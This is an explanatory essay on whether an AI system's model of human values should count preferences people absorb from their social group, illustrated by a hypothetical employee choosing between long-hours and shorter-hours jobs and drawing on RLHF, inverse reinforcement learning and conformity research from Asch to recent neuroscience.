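# Should an AI's model of human values count preferences people take from their social group?

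## The question and an example

Value alignment researchers try to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Values are hard to measure, so most working methods start from preferences. A preference is a ranking of one option above another, and people show their preferences in choices, ratings or statements. An AI system uses this data to build a *value model*, an internal estimate of what a person or a population values, and then uses the model to choose actions on their behalf. But people tend to want what the people around them want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that most alignment methods treat preferences as "asocial", meaning independent of other people's preferences and of society's norms. Designers who drop that assumption have to decide how to treat preferences that people pick up from a group.

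Suppose an employee named Lena joins a firm with two career tracks, one with long hours and faster promotion and the other with shorter hours and slower promotion. She arrives intending to take the shorter-hours track, but nearly everyone around her is on the long-hours one. After a year, she ranks the long-hours track higher and says so without hesitation. If most of her colleagues had chosen shorter hours, she would have ranked that track higher instead. Two other firms then offer her jobs, one with long hours and higher pay, the other with shorter hours that leave her evenings free. She asks her AI assistant to rank them. The assistant has a year of her messages and calendar entries, and a few remarks from before she joined the firm.

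### Three questions about Lena

Lena's case raises three separate questions: what she now prefers, whether that preference is hers, and whether an AI should act on it. Anyone who concludes that the assistant should put the long-hours job first because Lena prefers long hours treats these as one question.

What Lena now prefers is a question of psychological fact. *Conformity* is a shift in a person's choices, statements or preferences toward those of a group, where the group causes the shift. (Two people who arrive at the same view separately have not conformed.) The shift may be only *compliance*, where Lena goes along in public but privately disagrees, or it may be *internalisation*, where she comes to hold the group's preference privately, so that it persists when the group is not watching. The difference matters here because both offers come from other firms. If Lena has only complied,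 her reason for working late disappears when she leaves, whereas she would keep an internalised preference at the new firm.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many of the ratings developers use to train language models express no settled preference. They list some signs of a genuine preference: it stays the same over time and when the question is reworded, it predicts what the person does, and it fits with her related attitudes. An internalised preference for long hours could easily pass all these tests, which would show that Lena has the preference but not whether she has it in the right way.

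Whether the preference is Lena's own is a question about authenticity. An *authentic preference* is one that is the person's own in the sense that matters for acting on it, and philosophers dispute what that sense is. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) suggests that we get closer to authentic preferences by asking what a person would want if she were rational and well informed. Theories of autonomy offer other tests, some based on how she came to have the preference and some on whether she endorses it now. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes preferences as layered, with momentary wants at the bottom and commitments about which motives should govern one's conduct higher up. These higher preferences, about which preferences to have or act on, are called *second-order preferences*. Lena might want the long-hours job and either be glad that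 she wants it or wish that she didn't.

Neither answer settles whether an AI should act on the preference. Suppose Lena drinks espresso only because everyone at the office does. That would be a poor reason for a barista to refuse her order. Conversely, an assistant may have good reason to refuse to act on a malicious preference that is entirely a person's own. Gabriel distinguishes several things that an AI might follow, including a person's instructions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, and her interests, meaning what is objectively good for her. These can differ for Lena. Her year of late evenings suggests that she prefers the long-hours job, but her interests include her health and friendships as well as her pay, and may favour the other job. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) traces the habit of overlooking the difference between preferences and interests to economic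 theories that treat the satisfaction of preferences as a proxy for welfare.

### How an AI system gets a value model

Developers have several ways of building a value model, and conforming preferences get into each by a different door.

The usual way to fit a language model to human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks its simplest form into four steps. First, human raters rank the model's outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, where several raters have ranked the same output, the developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority. Third, they train a *reward model*, which scores any possible output to reflect the rankings. Fourth, they adjust the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

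The scores come from a simple piece of statistics. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, the standard reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every output $i$ has a hidden strength $r_i$ and that a rater prefers output $i$ to output $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}}.$$

The probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores, and a lead of two points corresponds to a probability of about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula does not include why a rater chose as she did. Suppose raters compare two answers to a question like Lena's, one that praises ambition and one that praises free evenings. If most of the raters have spent their working lives among people who admire long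 hours, the answer that praises ambition will tend to score higher, and people who never met those raters will get the resulting advice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such data as ground truth because raters judge under instructions, under time pressure and within a culture.

A rating project can also create agreement among its raters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes a screening test for raters, detailed written instructions, and a shared chat room where the researchers answered raters' questions. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), the researchers labelled some data themselves and kept the candidates who agreed with them most. Selecting raters this way changes nobody's view, although the resulting data may look the same as if raters had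 conformed. The instructions and chat room can change raters' views, but it is hard to tell from the published figures how much they did. The raters who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, and a separate group who had not been screened agreed about 77 per cent of the time, so the screening did not visibly make raters more alike.

Whether any of this is a fault depends on what the raters are for. Coyne distinguishes several possibilities, one of which is that raters extend the designers' own judgments to new cases. In that case, they are supposed to agree with the designers. But if they stand in for the wider population, pressure to agree distorts what the developers set out to measure.

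In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts instead with a record of what someone did, assumes that the person was acting to get as much reward as possible over time, and searches for a reward function under which those actions make sense. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published use of the method. Researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

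People do not always pick their best option, so these systems usually allow for error. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the most common rule in AI, known as Boltzmann rationality:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right).$$

Here $P(c)$ is the probability that the person makes choice $c$, $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is the utility she can expect from it, and $\beta$ sets how reliably she chooses the option with the highest expected utility. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she chooses the best option almost every time. Unless the designer includes Lena's colleagues in $U$, the model will represent their influence on her as a liking for long hours. Observing her behaviour alone will not correct this mistake. Lena stays at her desk until nine, but she might do so because she values the work or because she hates to be the first to leave. Many reward functions fit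 the same behaviour, which Rawat and Rust call the identification problem.

Lena's change of mind creates a further difficulty. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that several earlier attempts to model human error in reward inference all assume the person's way of acting stays fixed over time. A system built on that assumption would fit a single reward function to Lena's behavior both when she arrived and now that she stays late.

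The third route, a running profile of the user, is the one Lena's assistant would most plausibly use. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of someone who once said she likes Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. ChatGPT may take the earlier remark into account. Anthropic's *How does Claude’s memory work?* describes notes that Claude saves by topic during a conversation. OpenAI also wants ChatGPT's memory to follow users' stated preferences and stay current. This is sensible for a birthday party, which stops being a plan once the day is over, but it also means that Lena's new ranking gradually replaces her old one.

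Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a mathematical study from Google DeepMind, put this kind of updating into one line. If $V(t)$ is what the user values at time $t$ and $M(t)$ is the assistant's estimate of it, then

$$M(t+1) = (1-\lambda)\,M(t) + \lambda\,V(t),$$

where $\lambda$ is the speed at which the assistant learns. Put Lena on a scale from 0 (all for shorter hours) to 1 (all for long hours), and suppose she jumps from 0 to 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and monthly updates, the profile stands at about 0.72 twelve months later. Tomašev and colleagues also model social influence, as a pull on $V$ toward the average values of the user's neighbours in a network. So in their model the group moves Lena, and the profile then follows Lena. The updating rule takes in where she has got to and nothing about what moved her there.

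### Four treatments

If the assistant's designers have some idea that Lena's preference came from her colleagues, they could have the assistant respond in any of four ways.

1. *Count it as it stands.* Lena prefers long hours now, and where the preference came from is no business of the assistant's. It ranks the long-hours job first.

2. *Use it as evidence of what is good.* Her colleagues may have found out something about the long-hours track, say that people on it learn the trade faster. The assistant tries to work out what that is and whether the long-hours job on offer has it too. If the advantage was peculiar to the old firm, the preference gives the new job no support.

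3. *Credit it to an interest in belonging or coordination.* On this reading Lena wants to keep the same hours as the people she works with, and at her old firm those hours were long. The assistant finds out what hours people keep at each of the new firms and favours the job where she would be in step. That could well be the shorter-hours job.

4. *Discount it.* The assistant gives the preference less weight than her others, or none, and leans on what she wanted before she joined the firm. If nothing else tips the balance, it ranks the shorter-hours job first.

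The middle two treatments correspond to two causes of conformity. In *Conformity Concerns*, Orzach (2025) models people who imitate their peers either to adapt to some fact that affects everyone's decision or to match what their peers prefer. Psychologists draw a similar distinction between *informational influence*, where a person takes others' choices as evidence of what is true or good, and *normative influence*, where a person wants others' approval or fears their disapproval. Both may well have influenced Lena at once, and an assistant could mix the two treatments accordingly. It would still need to estimate the proportions, because the treatments depend on different facts and can produce different rankings.

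People who take preferences as given lean toward counting Lena's as it stands. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who criticize this approach, call it "preferentist" and consider it the dominant practice in alignment. Part of its appeal is practical, since Gabriel notes that an AI can work with revealed preferences using data it already has. The assistant also doesn't have to judge Lena's character.

Theorists of autonomy would check whether Lena's preference is authentic before counting it, and would have the assistant discount it if it failed their test. Many preferences with a social origin could pass, and Lena's may be one of them.

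People who want to align AI to social norms start from the standards of a group, or of a role such as assistant, and treat an individual's preferences as one input among others. Gabriel thinks it may be prudent to align AI with a community's moral beliefs, since shared values help people cooperate. The social-norms approach fits best with the belonging and evidence treatments, because it allows that a group's way of doing things can be worth something to its members, but it doesn't require approving of everything the group does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow normative standards suited to their social roles, but they also warn that many social norms are oppressive and shape preferences against a person's own interests.

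## How groups change what people choose and want

Lena's ranking could have changed for several reasons, and how long the new one lasts may depend on the reason. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, introduced the distinction between informational and normative influence. They had students compare the lengths of lines after learning what other people had answered. Some students sat face to face with the others, while some sat in cubicles and answered anonymously by pressing a button. The students in the cubicles conformed less, presumably because they had nobody to please. They still conformed somewhat, and Deutsch and Gerard concluded that they were also treating the other answers as evidence about the lines.

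A preference based on what a group seems to know should weaken under different conditions than one based on wanting the group's approval. Suppose Lena came to favour long hours because she took her colleagues' choices as evidence that people on that track learn more. Her preference should weaken if she discovers that they learned nothing, but not when they leave the room, since the evidence is still as good as it was. Now suppose she went along with them for their approval. Whether they are right about the track then makes little difference, because they will approve of her either way. Her preference should weaken when they can no longer see what she does, or when she stops caring what they think.

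### Compliance, identification and internalisation

Kelman (1958), in *Compliance, Identification, and Internalization*, looked at how deep the change goes. He added a middle case to the two in Lena's example. He called it *identification*, when a person adopts a group's view because she values her relationship with its members or wants to be like them. She holds the view even in private, but she holds it as a member of the group.

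Kelman's experiment separated the three by varying the source of influence. In 1954, shortly before the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools, he played a recorded interview to first-year students at a Black college in the United States. The speaker argued that some private Black colleges should stay all-Black even if segregation ended. Some students believed the speaker controlled their college's funding, others that he was a prominent student leader, and others that he was an expert on the history of Black Americans. Kelman then asked the students for their opinions, first on a signed form, then on an anonymous one, and again anonymously a week or more later in a different setting. Students who believed the speaker controlled the funding agreed with him mainly on the signed form. Those who had heard the student leader also agreed on the first anonymous form, but their agreement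 had faded by the later one, while agreement with the expert lasted best.

The table applies Kelman's three processes to a group like Lena's.

| Process | Why she goes along | If the group leaves | If the group turns out to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | To get a reward or avoid a penalty | She stops | She carries on while they are watching |
| Identification | To be like them, or to stay close to them | She carries on while the relationship matters to her | She carries on unless she thinks less of them |
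| Internalisation | The view fits her own values or beliefs | She carries on | She reconsiders if the view rested on their judgement |

If Lena identifies with her colleagues, she will sincerely rank long hours first even on an anonymous form, so asking her once in private would not distinguish her from someone who has internalised the preference. But she may lose the preference within months of joining another firm, as she starts to identify with her new colleagues.

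### Wrong answers about lines

Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s are the best-known evidence that people follow a group even when it is plainly wrong. A participant looked at a line and said aloud which of three other lines had the same length. The other people in the room were secretly working for Asch, and on certain trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the participant's turn. Franzen and Mader (2023) report in *The power of social influence* that Asch's 123 participants gave wrong answers on 36.8 per cent of those trials overall, though some participants gave in far more often than others.

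Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, pooled 133 experiments of this kind from 17 countries. They found that conformity was higher in collectivist countries, where people tend to put group ties ahead of personal independence, than in individualist ones, and that it had declined in the United States since the 1950s. Franzen and Mader report an average error rate of 25 per cent across the 44 strict replications in Bond and Smith's analysis.

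Franzen and Mader ran the experiment again in 2021 with 210 people, mostly students, recruited on the campus of the University of Bern. Each participant sat in the fifth of six seats, with confederates in the others, and judged ten sets of lines. On the four trials where the confederates answered correctly, almost no participant made a mistake. On the six where they answered wrongly, participants made errors 33 per cent of the time, with rates ranging from 10 per cent on one trial to 47 per cent on another. Franzen and Mader take their result, together with recent ones from Japan and Bosnia and Herzegovina, as evidence that group influence on judgement is universal. That may be true, but Bond and Smith's comparison suggests that the strength of the influence varies from place to place.

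Franzen and Mader's Bern study introduced a reward for accuracy, promising about half of the participants one Swiss franc for every correct answer on top of the 20 francs that everyone received. On the trials where the confederates answered wrongly, the error rate was 25 per cent with the reward and 33 per cent without it, or about 1.5 wrong answers out of six instead of 2. Paying people to be right should not make them ignore good evidence, so the drop suggests that some of the participants without the reward knew the right answer and didn't give it. The remaining errors are harder to explain. Some participants may have doubted their own eyes, and others may have thought one franc was too little for disagreeing with the group.

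Earlier experiments with payment had mixed results, and Franzen and Mader call the evidence inconclusive. In one experiment they describe, Baron and colleagues asked 90 people to identify suspects in an eyewitness task alongside two confederates who were always wrong. When the task was easy, a chance of winning $20 for accuracy cut conformity by about half, to 15 per cent. When the task was hard, the same prize increased conformity. In another experiment, Bhanot and Williamson showed 391 people online the most popular answers to trivia questions, and paying them for correct answers made them follow the majority more. The distinction between the two influences would explain much of this pattern. When people are paid for accuracy, those who can see the answer for themselves have less reason to give in to the group, while those who can't have more reason to consult others. However, the samples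 in Baron and colleagues' experiment were small, and these experiments weren't designed to be compared.

If participants in the line task conform to gain approval, then people with a strong need for approval should conform more. Franzen and Mader measured need for approval with a ten-item questionnaire and found no significant relationship with conformity in the whole sample, although there was a small one among women. Intelligence and self-esteem weren't significantly related to conformity either. Of the personality traits they measured, only openness was convincingly related to conformity, with more open people conforming less. Either the questionnaire is a poor measure of the motive, or a general desire for approval has little to do with reluctance to contradict five people in a row.

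### Political opinions

After the line task, Franzen and Mader asked the same groups five political questions and randomised whether the confederates answered yes or no. When the confederates said that Swiss trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of participants agreed, compared with 29 per cent when the confederates said no. The figures were 81 and 33 per cent for giving citizens more liberties, and 27 and 3 per cent for giving the federal government more power. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points.

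Franzen and Mader call this a conformity rate of 38 per cent, which is right on a simple assumption. Suppose that a share $c$ of participants repeat whatever the group says, and that of the rest a share $q$ would say yes regardless. Then the proportions saying yes are

$$\text{after a yes: } c + (1-c)\,q \qquad\qquad \text{after a no: } (1-c)\,q,$$

and the difference between them is $c$. The assumption fails if some people react against the group, or if hearing the others makes a few participants think about the question again.

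In an older experiment by Richard Crutchfield, which Franzen and Mader also describe, 19 per cent of people who answered alone agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened. Among people under group pressure, 58 per cent agreed, although their answers were anonymous.

It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to Lena. The Swiss questions were general and fairly mild, and Franzen and Mader point out that many participants may never have thought much about them. Lena has thought about her working hours, so she may conform less than they did. But she may also conform more, because she sees her colleagues every day and the confederates were strangers. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* reports that in the Bosnian replication, by Ušto and colleagues, participants conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group. Neither the line task nor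 the political questions measured what participants privately thought afterwards. In Bern, participants filled in a questionnaire alone in another room, but it covered their personalities and not their politics.

### Songs, comments and T-shirts

A group can be wrong about the length of a line, because the length doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. It is less clear what would make a group wrong about whether a song is good.

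For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others entered one of eight worlds, where they also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with no downloads, and the researchers assigned visitors at random, so any differences between the worlds had to come from chance and from visitors influencing one another.

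In the worlds with download counts, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than among visitors who chose independently. Success was also harder to predict. The songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly, and those they liked least rarely did well, but the songs in between could finish at almost any rank, and one of them came first in one world and fortieth in another.

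The download counts may not have changed people's taste in music. Krumme and colleagues (2012) analysed the same data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* and found that the counts affected which songs visitors played, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. On this analysis, visitors used popularity to decide which songs to try and then judged each song for themselves. A group can therefore have a large effect on what people choose without changing what they like, by affecting which options they get to know. Lena may have had a similar experience, if she tried the long-hours track only because everyone else was on it and then found that she enjoyed the work.

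Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested the effect of a single vote. Over five months, they randomly gave each of 101,281 new comments on a social news site an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote. The first reader to see a comment with the extra up-vote was 32 per cent more likely to up-vote it too, and these comments finished with ratings 25 per cent higher on average. The extra down-votes did not have a matching effect, because other users tended to correct them. Because the added votes were random, they carried no information about a comment's quality, but readers had no way of knowing that. The up-vote effect appeared for some topics, such as politics and business, but not for others, such as economics and general news.

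These two experiments took place online, mostly among strangers, so participants had little approval to gain. That makes informational influence the likelier explanation, but the experiments don't rule out that people go along with others out of habit, even when nobody is watching.

Kobayashi, Makino and colleagues (2026), in *Informational and Normative Influence on Conformity in Autism*, tried to measure informational and normative influence separately in the same people. In one task, participants rated 100 T-shirt designs, saw what they believed were other people's ratings, and later rated the designs again. In the other, they estimated how many dots had flashed on a screen, saw other people's estimates, and could revise their own, with a bonus for accuracy. The researchers treated the T-shirt task as a test of normative influence and the dot task as a test of informational influence.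 They expected the 30 autistic participants to conform less than the 30 others on T-shirts and about as much on dots. Instead, the autistic participants conformed about as much on T-shirts and less on dots. Nine of them never revised a dot estimate, and without those nine the difference between the groups disappeared.

The result suggests that the two tasks involve different processes, since a person can respond to others' opinions in one and ignore them in the other. It is less certain that the T-shirt task measures a wish for approval. Kobayashi and colleagues reason that it does, because a matter of taste has no correct answer for other people to know. But someone who is unsure about fashion might well take the ratings as evidence of how the shirt will look to others, or even of whether it is a good design.

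For some questions, the majority helps determine the right answer as well as providing evidence about it. A word means what most speakers use it to mean, so anyone learning a language has a good reason to follow them. In a study listed in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity*, Pham and Buchsbaum found that four- and five-year-olds relied on the majority more in a language task than in a task about causes. The best working hours for a person may also depend partly on what the majority does, since it is easier to keep the same hours as one's colleagues.

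### Whether the preference changes or only the report of it

Comparing public with private answers may not show whether someone has only complied, because people may repeat the group's opinion without believing it even when they think nobody will know. Zaki, Schirmer and Mitchell (2011) raise this doubt in *Social Influence Modulates the Neural Computation of Value*, citing Bond and Smith's finding that people conformed as much in anonymous answers as in public ones. This was true even in versions of Asch's line task, where it is hard to believe that participants had come to see the lines differently. People may obey a norm in private from habit, or because they imagine an audience.

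The comparison also has design problems. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* notes that experimenters have usually compared one group who answer publicly with another who answer privately, so ordinary differences between the groups can hide the effect. The private condition is also odd, because the participant writes an answer down while everyone else speaks aloud.

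Some researchers have therefore looked at the brain, often using photographs of faces. In a study by Klucharev, Hytönen and colleagues (2009), *Reinforcement learning signal predicts social conformity*, participants lay in a scanner, rated how attractive each face was, and then saw a rating that supposedly came from a group. When they later rated the faces again, their ratings had moved towards the group's. According to *The neuroscience of social conformity*, when a participant disagreed with the group, activity rose in an area involved in processing conflict and fell in the nucleus accumbens, an area associated with expecting a reward. The larger these changes were, the more people later conformed. Klucharev and colleagues compared the pattern to a *prediction error*, which in theories of learning is the gap between the reward someone expected and the reward they got. On this account, people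 learn from disagreeing with a group in the same way that they learn from getting less reward than they expected.

Zaki and colleagues had fourteen young men rate 180 women's faces on a seven-point scale. For most of the faces, the men then saw a computer-generated number that they believed was the average rating from several hundred other men. About half an hour later, they rated the faces again in a brain scanner, without seeing the group ratings. Their ratings rose by an average of 0.10 points for faces the supposed group had liked more than they did, and fell by an average of 0.33 points for faces it had liked less. Activity in the nucleus accumbens and the orbitofrontal cortex, both of which track how much someone values a thing, was higher for the faces the group had liked more than for those it had liked less. The researchers confirmed that these areas responded to value by having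 the same men play a game for $2 prizes.

They argue that pressure to agree can change what people report but has no clear way to change activity in brain areas that represent value, so if that activity changes, the participants must have accepted the group's view. This argument is weak because it assumes the activity was a response to the face. The nucleus accumbens also responds to agreement itself, as Klucharev and colleagues found. In *How the Opinion of Others Affects Our Valuation of Objects*, Campbell-Meiklejohn, Bach and colleagues (2010) scanned 28 adults and found that agreeing with two expert reviewers about music activated an area that also responded when participants received something they valued. So a man in the face study might have found the face more attractive, or he might have remembered, perhaps dimly, that other men liked it and found that pleasant. The half-hour delay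 and the large number of faces make the second explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

A similar experiment with music gave a different result. Berns and colleagues asked adolescents to rate songs, told them how popular the songs were, and had them rate the songs again within seconds. Their ratings moved towards popular opinion, but activity in the two value areas did not change with them. Activity increased in areas that Berns and colleagues associated with anxiety about rejection, which would fit compliance. Zaki and colleagues suggest that the adolescents may have feared rejection more than adults do, and that asking them again so soon drew attention to their disagreement with popular opinion.

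In *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity*, Mauter and Liljeholm (2026) question whether agreement works as a reward. They had people gamble online in groups of three. On each trial, everyone picked one of two shapes, then saw what both shapes paid and what the other two people had picked. Since both payoffs were shown and came from the same distribution, the others' choices carried no useful information. But participants were more likely to stay with a shape that had just lost if both of the others had picked it than if neither had.

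One explanation is that agreement is pleasant. Mauter and Liljeholm write this as a rule for updating the value $V$ that a person assigns to a shape:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,\bigl(m + \gamma\,c - V\bigr).$$

Here $m$ is the money the shape paid, $c$ is the number of other people who chose it, $\gamma$ is how much the person enjoys agreement, and $\alpha$ is how quickly she learns. In the alternative model, only money is a reward, and people have a separate tendency to copy the choices they see. This model fitted the choices better. The researchers also showed a different background colour for each combination of winning or losing with agreeing or disagreeing. If agreement were a reward, participants should have come to like the colours that went with it. They came to like the colours that went with winning money, but showed no sign of the same effect for agreement. A second study gave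 much the same results, and the two studies had 359 participants in total. Participants were only agreeing with two strangers about shapes, so the finding may not extend to colleagues or friends. But it shows that people can copy a choice without any detectable sign that they enjoy agreeing with others.

Together, the scans are some evidence that conformity isn't always lip service. They don't show whether the influence was informational or normative, because *MEG signatures of long-term effects of agreement and disagreement with the majority* describes prediction-error mechanisms as seemingly involved in both. The results are also averages over small samples, so they can't show whether any given participant merely complied. Someone whose brain responds more strongly to long hours after a year at the firm may still wish it didn't.

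### A statistical problem with the face ratings

The face-rating experiments have a statistical flaw that can make participants appear to follow the group when their preferences haven't changed. Suppose a participant who would usually give a face a 5 happens to give it a 7 today. On an eight-point scale there is more room below 7 than above it, so the invented group rating will probably be lower than his. When he sees the face again, he gives it his usual 5 and appears to have followed the group. Statisticians call this drift of unusual scores back towards the average *regression to the mean*.

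Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology studies*, showed that the flaw could create the appearance of conformity where there was none. They told 13 students that a group's rating of each face would appear on the screen but be invisible to them. The computer generated the group ratings as usual but kept them hidden. When Yu and Chen analysed the results using Klucharev and colleagues' method, they found a highly significant shift towards the ratings the students had never seen. The shift disappeared when they compared only faces that had started with similar ratings.

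Zaki and colleagues had already matched their faces in this way, so the objection does not touch their result. Kobayashi and colleagues used another remedy, which was to include the first rating in the statistical model:

$$\text{change} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,(\text{own first rating}) + \beta_2\,(\text{group rating} - \text{own first rating}).$$

The coefficient $\beta_1$ accounts for the drift back to the average, and $\beta_2$ measures how far people with the same first rating move towards the group. Studies that made neither correction may have overstated how much people conform, though Yu and Chen's experiment gives no reason to think the true effect is zero.

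### How long the change lasts

Compliance is a less plausible explanation for a preference that outlasts the situation that produced it. In *Conformity to the opinions of other people* (Huang, Kendrick and Yu, 2014), students rated 280 faces, saw a peer group's ratings, and rated the faces again after one day, three days, seven days or three months. Their ratings were still closer to the group's after one day and after three, but the researchers found no effect after seven days or three months. The researchers controlled for regression to the mean, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Personal Judgments Are Swayed by Group Opinion, but Only for 3 Days*.

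Huang and colleagues conclude that the group briefly changed what the students privately thought. A momentary wish to fit in does not easily explain a change that lasts three days, but the students repeated the same task in the same laboratory, and some may have remembered what the group had said. Three days is also not necessarily a general limit, because the students saw each group rating only once, for a face that meant nothing to them.

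Repeated influence can last longer. *Prolonged visual perceptual changes induced by short-term dyadic training* reports that 90 minutes of training in pairs, with biased feedback, shifted where people drew the line between two categories of image, and that the shift was still measurable up to six weeks later when they were tested without a partner. Theodore Newcomb studied students at Bennington College, many of whom became more liberal there in the 1930s. When he traced them some 25 years later, most were still liberal, and they had tended to marry and befriend people who shared their politics. Their college friends may have changed them permanently, or their later friends and spouses may have kept them liberal.

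Lena has spent a year with her colleagues, so her case looks more like the Bennington study than a short face-rating experiment. If she takes the shorter-hours job, her preference for long hours could persist for years or disappear once she leaves her colleagues.

### Copying the majority more than proportionally

The people in these experiments faced a group whose opinion was already fixed. In an actual firm, each newcomer who conforms becomes part of the group that the next newcomer meets. Boyd and Richerson (1985), in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*, studied how such copying affects a population over many generations. They were particularly interested in *conformist transmission*, in which people are disproportionately likely to copy the majority. For example, if 70 per cent of a group do something, a conformist learner has a more than 70 per cent chance of doing it too (*Copy-the-majority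 of instances or individuals*).

This definition of conformity is stricter than the everyday one. A newcomer who copies a randomly chosen colleague has a 70 per cent chance of joining a 70 per cent majority. The group has influenced her, and in the everyday sense she has conformed, but if everyone learns this way, the split in the firm will on average stay the same.

*Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* gives a simple formula for the difference. If a share $x$ of the population has option A and everyone else has option B, then the probability that a learner adopts A is

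$$P(A) = \frac{x^{f}}{x^{f} + (1-x)^{f}},$$

where $f$ sets the strength of conformity. At $f = 1$ the formula reduces to $P(A) = x$, which is proportional copying. When $f$ is greater than 1, the larger group attracts more than its share.

Suppose that 60 of the 100 people at Lena's firm are on the long-hours track, that all of them leave, and that 100 newcomers choose their tracks after watching them. With $f = 2$, each newcomer picks long hours with probability

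$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 0.4^2} = \frac{0.36}{0.52} \approx 0.69.$$

So about 69 of the newcomers will be on the long-hours track, compared with 60 under proportional copying. If each later generation learns from the one before it in the same way, the expected number rises to about 84, then 96, and then nearly everyone. A weaker tendency has the same effect more slowly. With $f = 1.1$, the number rises only from 60 to 61 in the first generation, and the majority takes 26 generations to pass 99 per cent.

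Long hours can spread in this example even if nobody prefers them at the start or feels any pressure. Suppose each newcomer asks three people at random and does what most of them do. With 60 per cent of the firm on the long-hours track, at least two of the three will be on it about 65 per cent of the time, so the track's share tends to grow as newcomers join. If the firm had begun with 40 people on the long-hours track instead of 60, the same rule would have moved it towards shorter hours. This kind of copying, called conformist transmission, makes people within a group more alike. *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals* notes that it also keeps differences between groups stable even when people move between them.

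Showing that real people copy this way is harder than the formula suggests. Researchers have usually looked for an S-shaped curve, in which people join small groups less often than the groups' shares would predict and large groups more often. *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* (Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2016) used simulated populations of individual learners to show that the same curve can appear under realistic conditions without conformist transmission. To tell whether newcomers at Lena's firm copy disproportionately, a researcher would need to know how many ended up on each track, whom each newcomer had watched, and what other information each had.

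## What an AI can infer from a choice made in a group

Lena's assistant knows which track she chose and which tracks her colleagues are on. To rank jobs at other firms, it also needs some idea of what she would choose among different colleagues, which it has never seen. A small model shows what it would have to find out. Let $P$ be the probability that a person like Lena chooses the long-hours track, and let $m$ be the share of her colleagues who have chosen it. Then

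$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = d + c\,(2m-1).$$

The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of choosing long hours. It is zero when the two tracks are equally likely, and it rises as long hours become more likely. On the right, $d$ is the person's private leaning towards long hours and $c$ is the strength of the group's influence. The term in brackets runs from −1, when all her colleagues are on the shorter-hours track, to 1, when they are all on the long-hours track. It is zero when her colleagues are evenly divided, so the log-odds then depend only on her private leaning.

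Suppose that 88 per cent of people like Lena choose long hours when all their colleagues have done so. (The figures in this example are invented.) That corresponds to log-odds of 2, so $d + c = 2$. Any $d$ and $c$ that add up to 2 fit this figure equally well. The table gives four such pairs and, for each, the percentage of people who would choose long hours in three kinds of firm.

| Private leaning $d$ | Pull of the group $c$ | All colleagues on long hours | Colleagues evenly divided | All colleagues on shorter hours |
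|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| −1 | 3 | 88% | 27% | 2% |

People in the top row would choose long hours anywhere. People in the bottom row privately lean towards shorter hours, and hardly any of them would choose long hours if their colleagues didn't. An assistant that had only watched people at firms like Lena's could not tell which row they belonged in, even if it watched a million more of them. The extra observations would only make it more certain of the 88 per cent figure.

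Watching people in a different kind of group does help. Suppose 60 per cent of people like Lena choose long hours when their colleagues are evenly divided. The group's pull cancels out, so $d$ is the log-odds of 60 per cent, which is about 0.4, and $c$ must be about 1.6. If everyone else at a firm is on the shorter-hours track, the log-odds are 0.4 − 1.6 = −1.2, and the model predicts that 23 per cent will choose long hours. The assistant's designers could check that prediction if they had data from such a firm.

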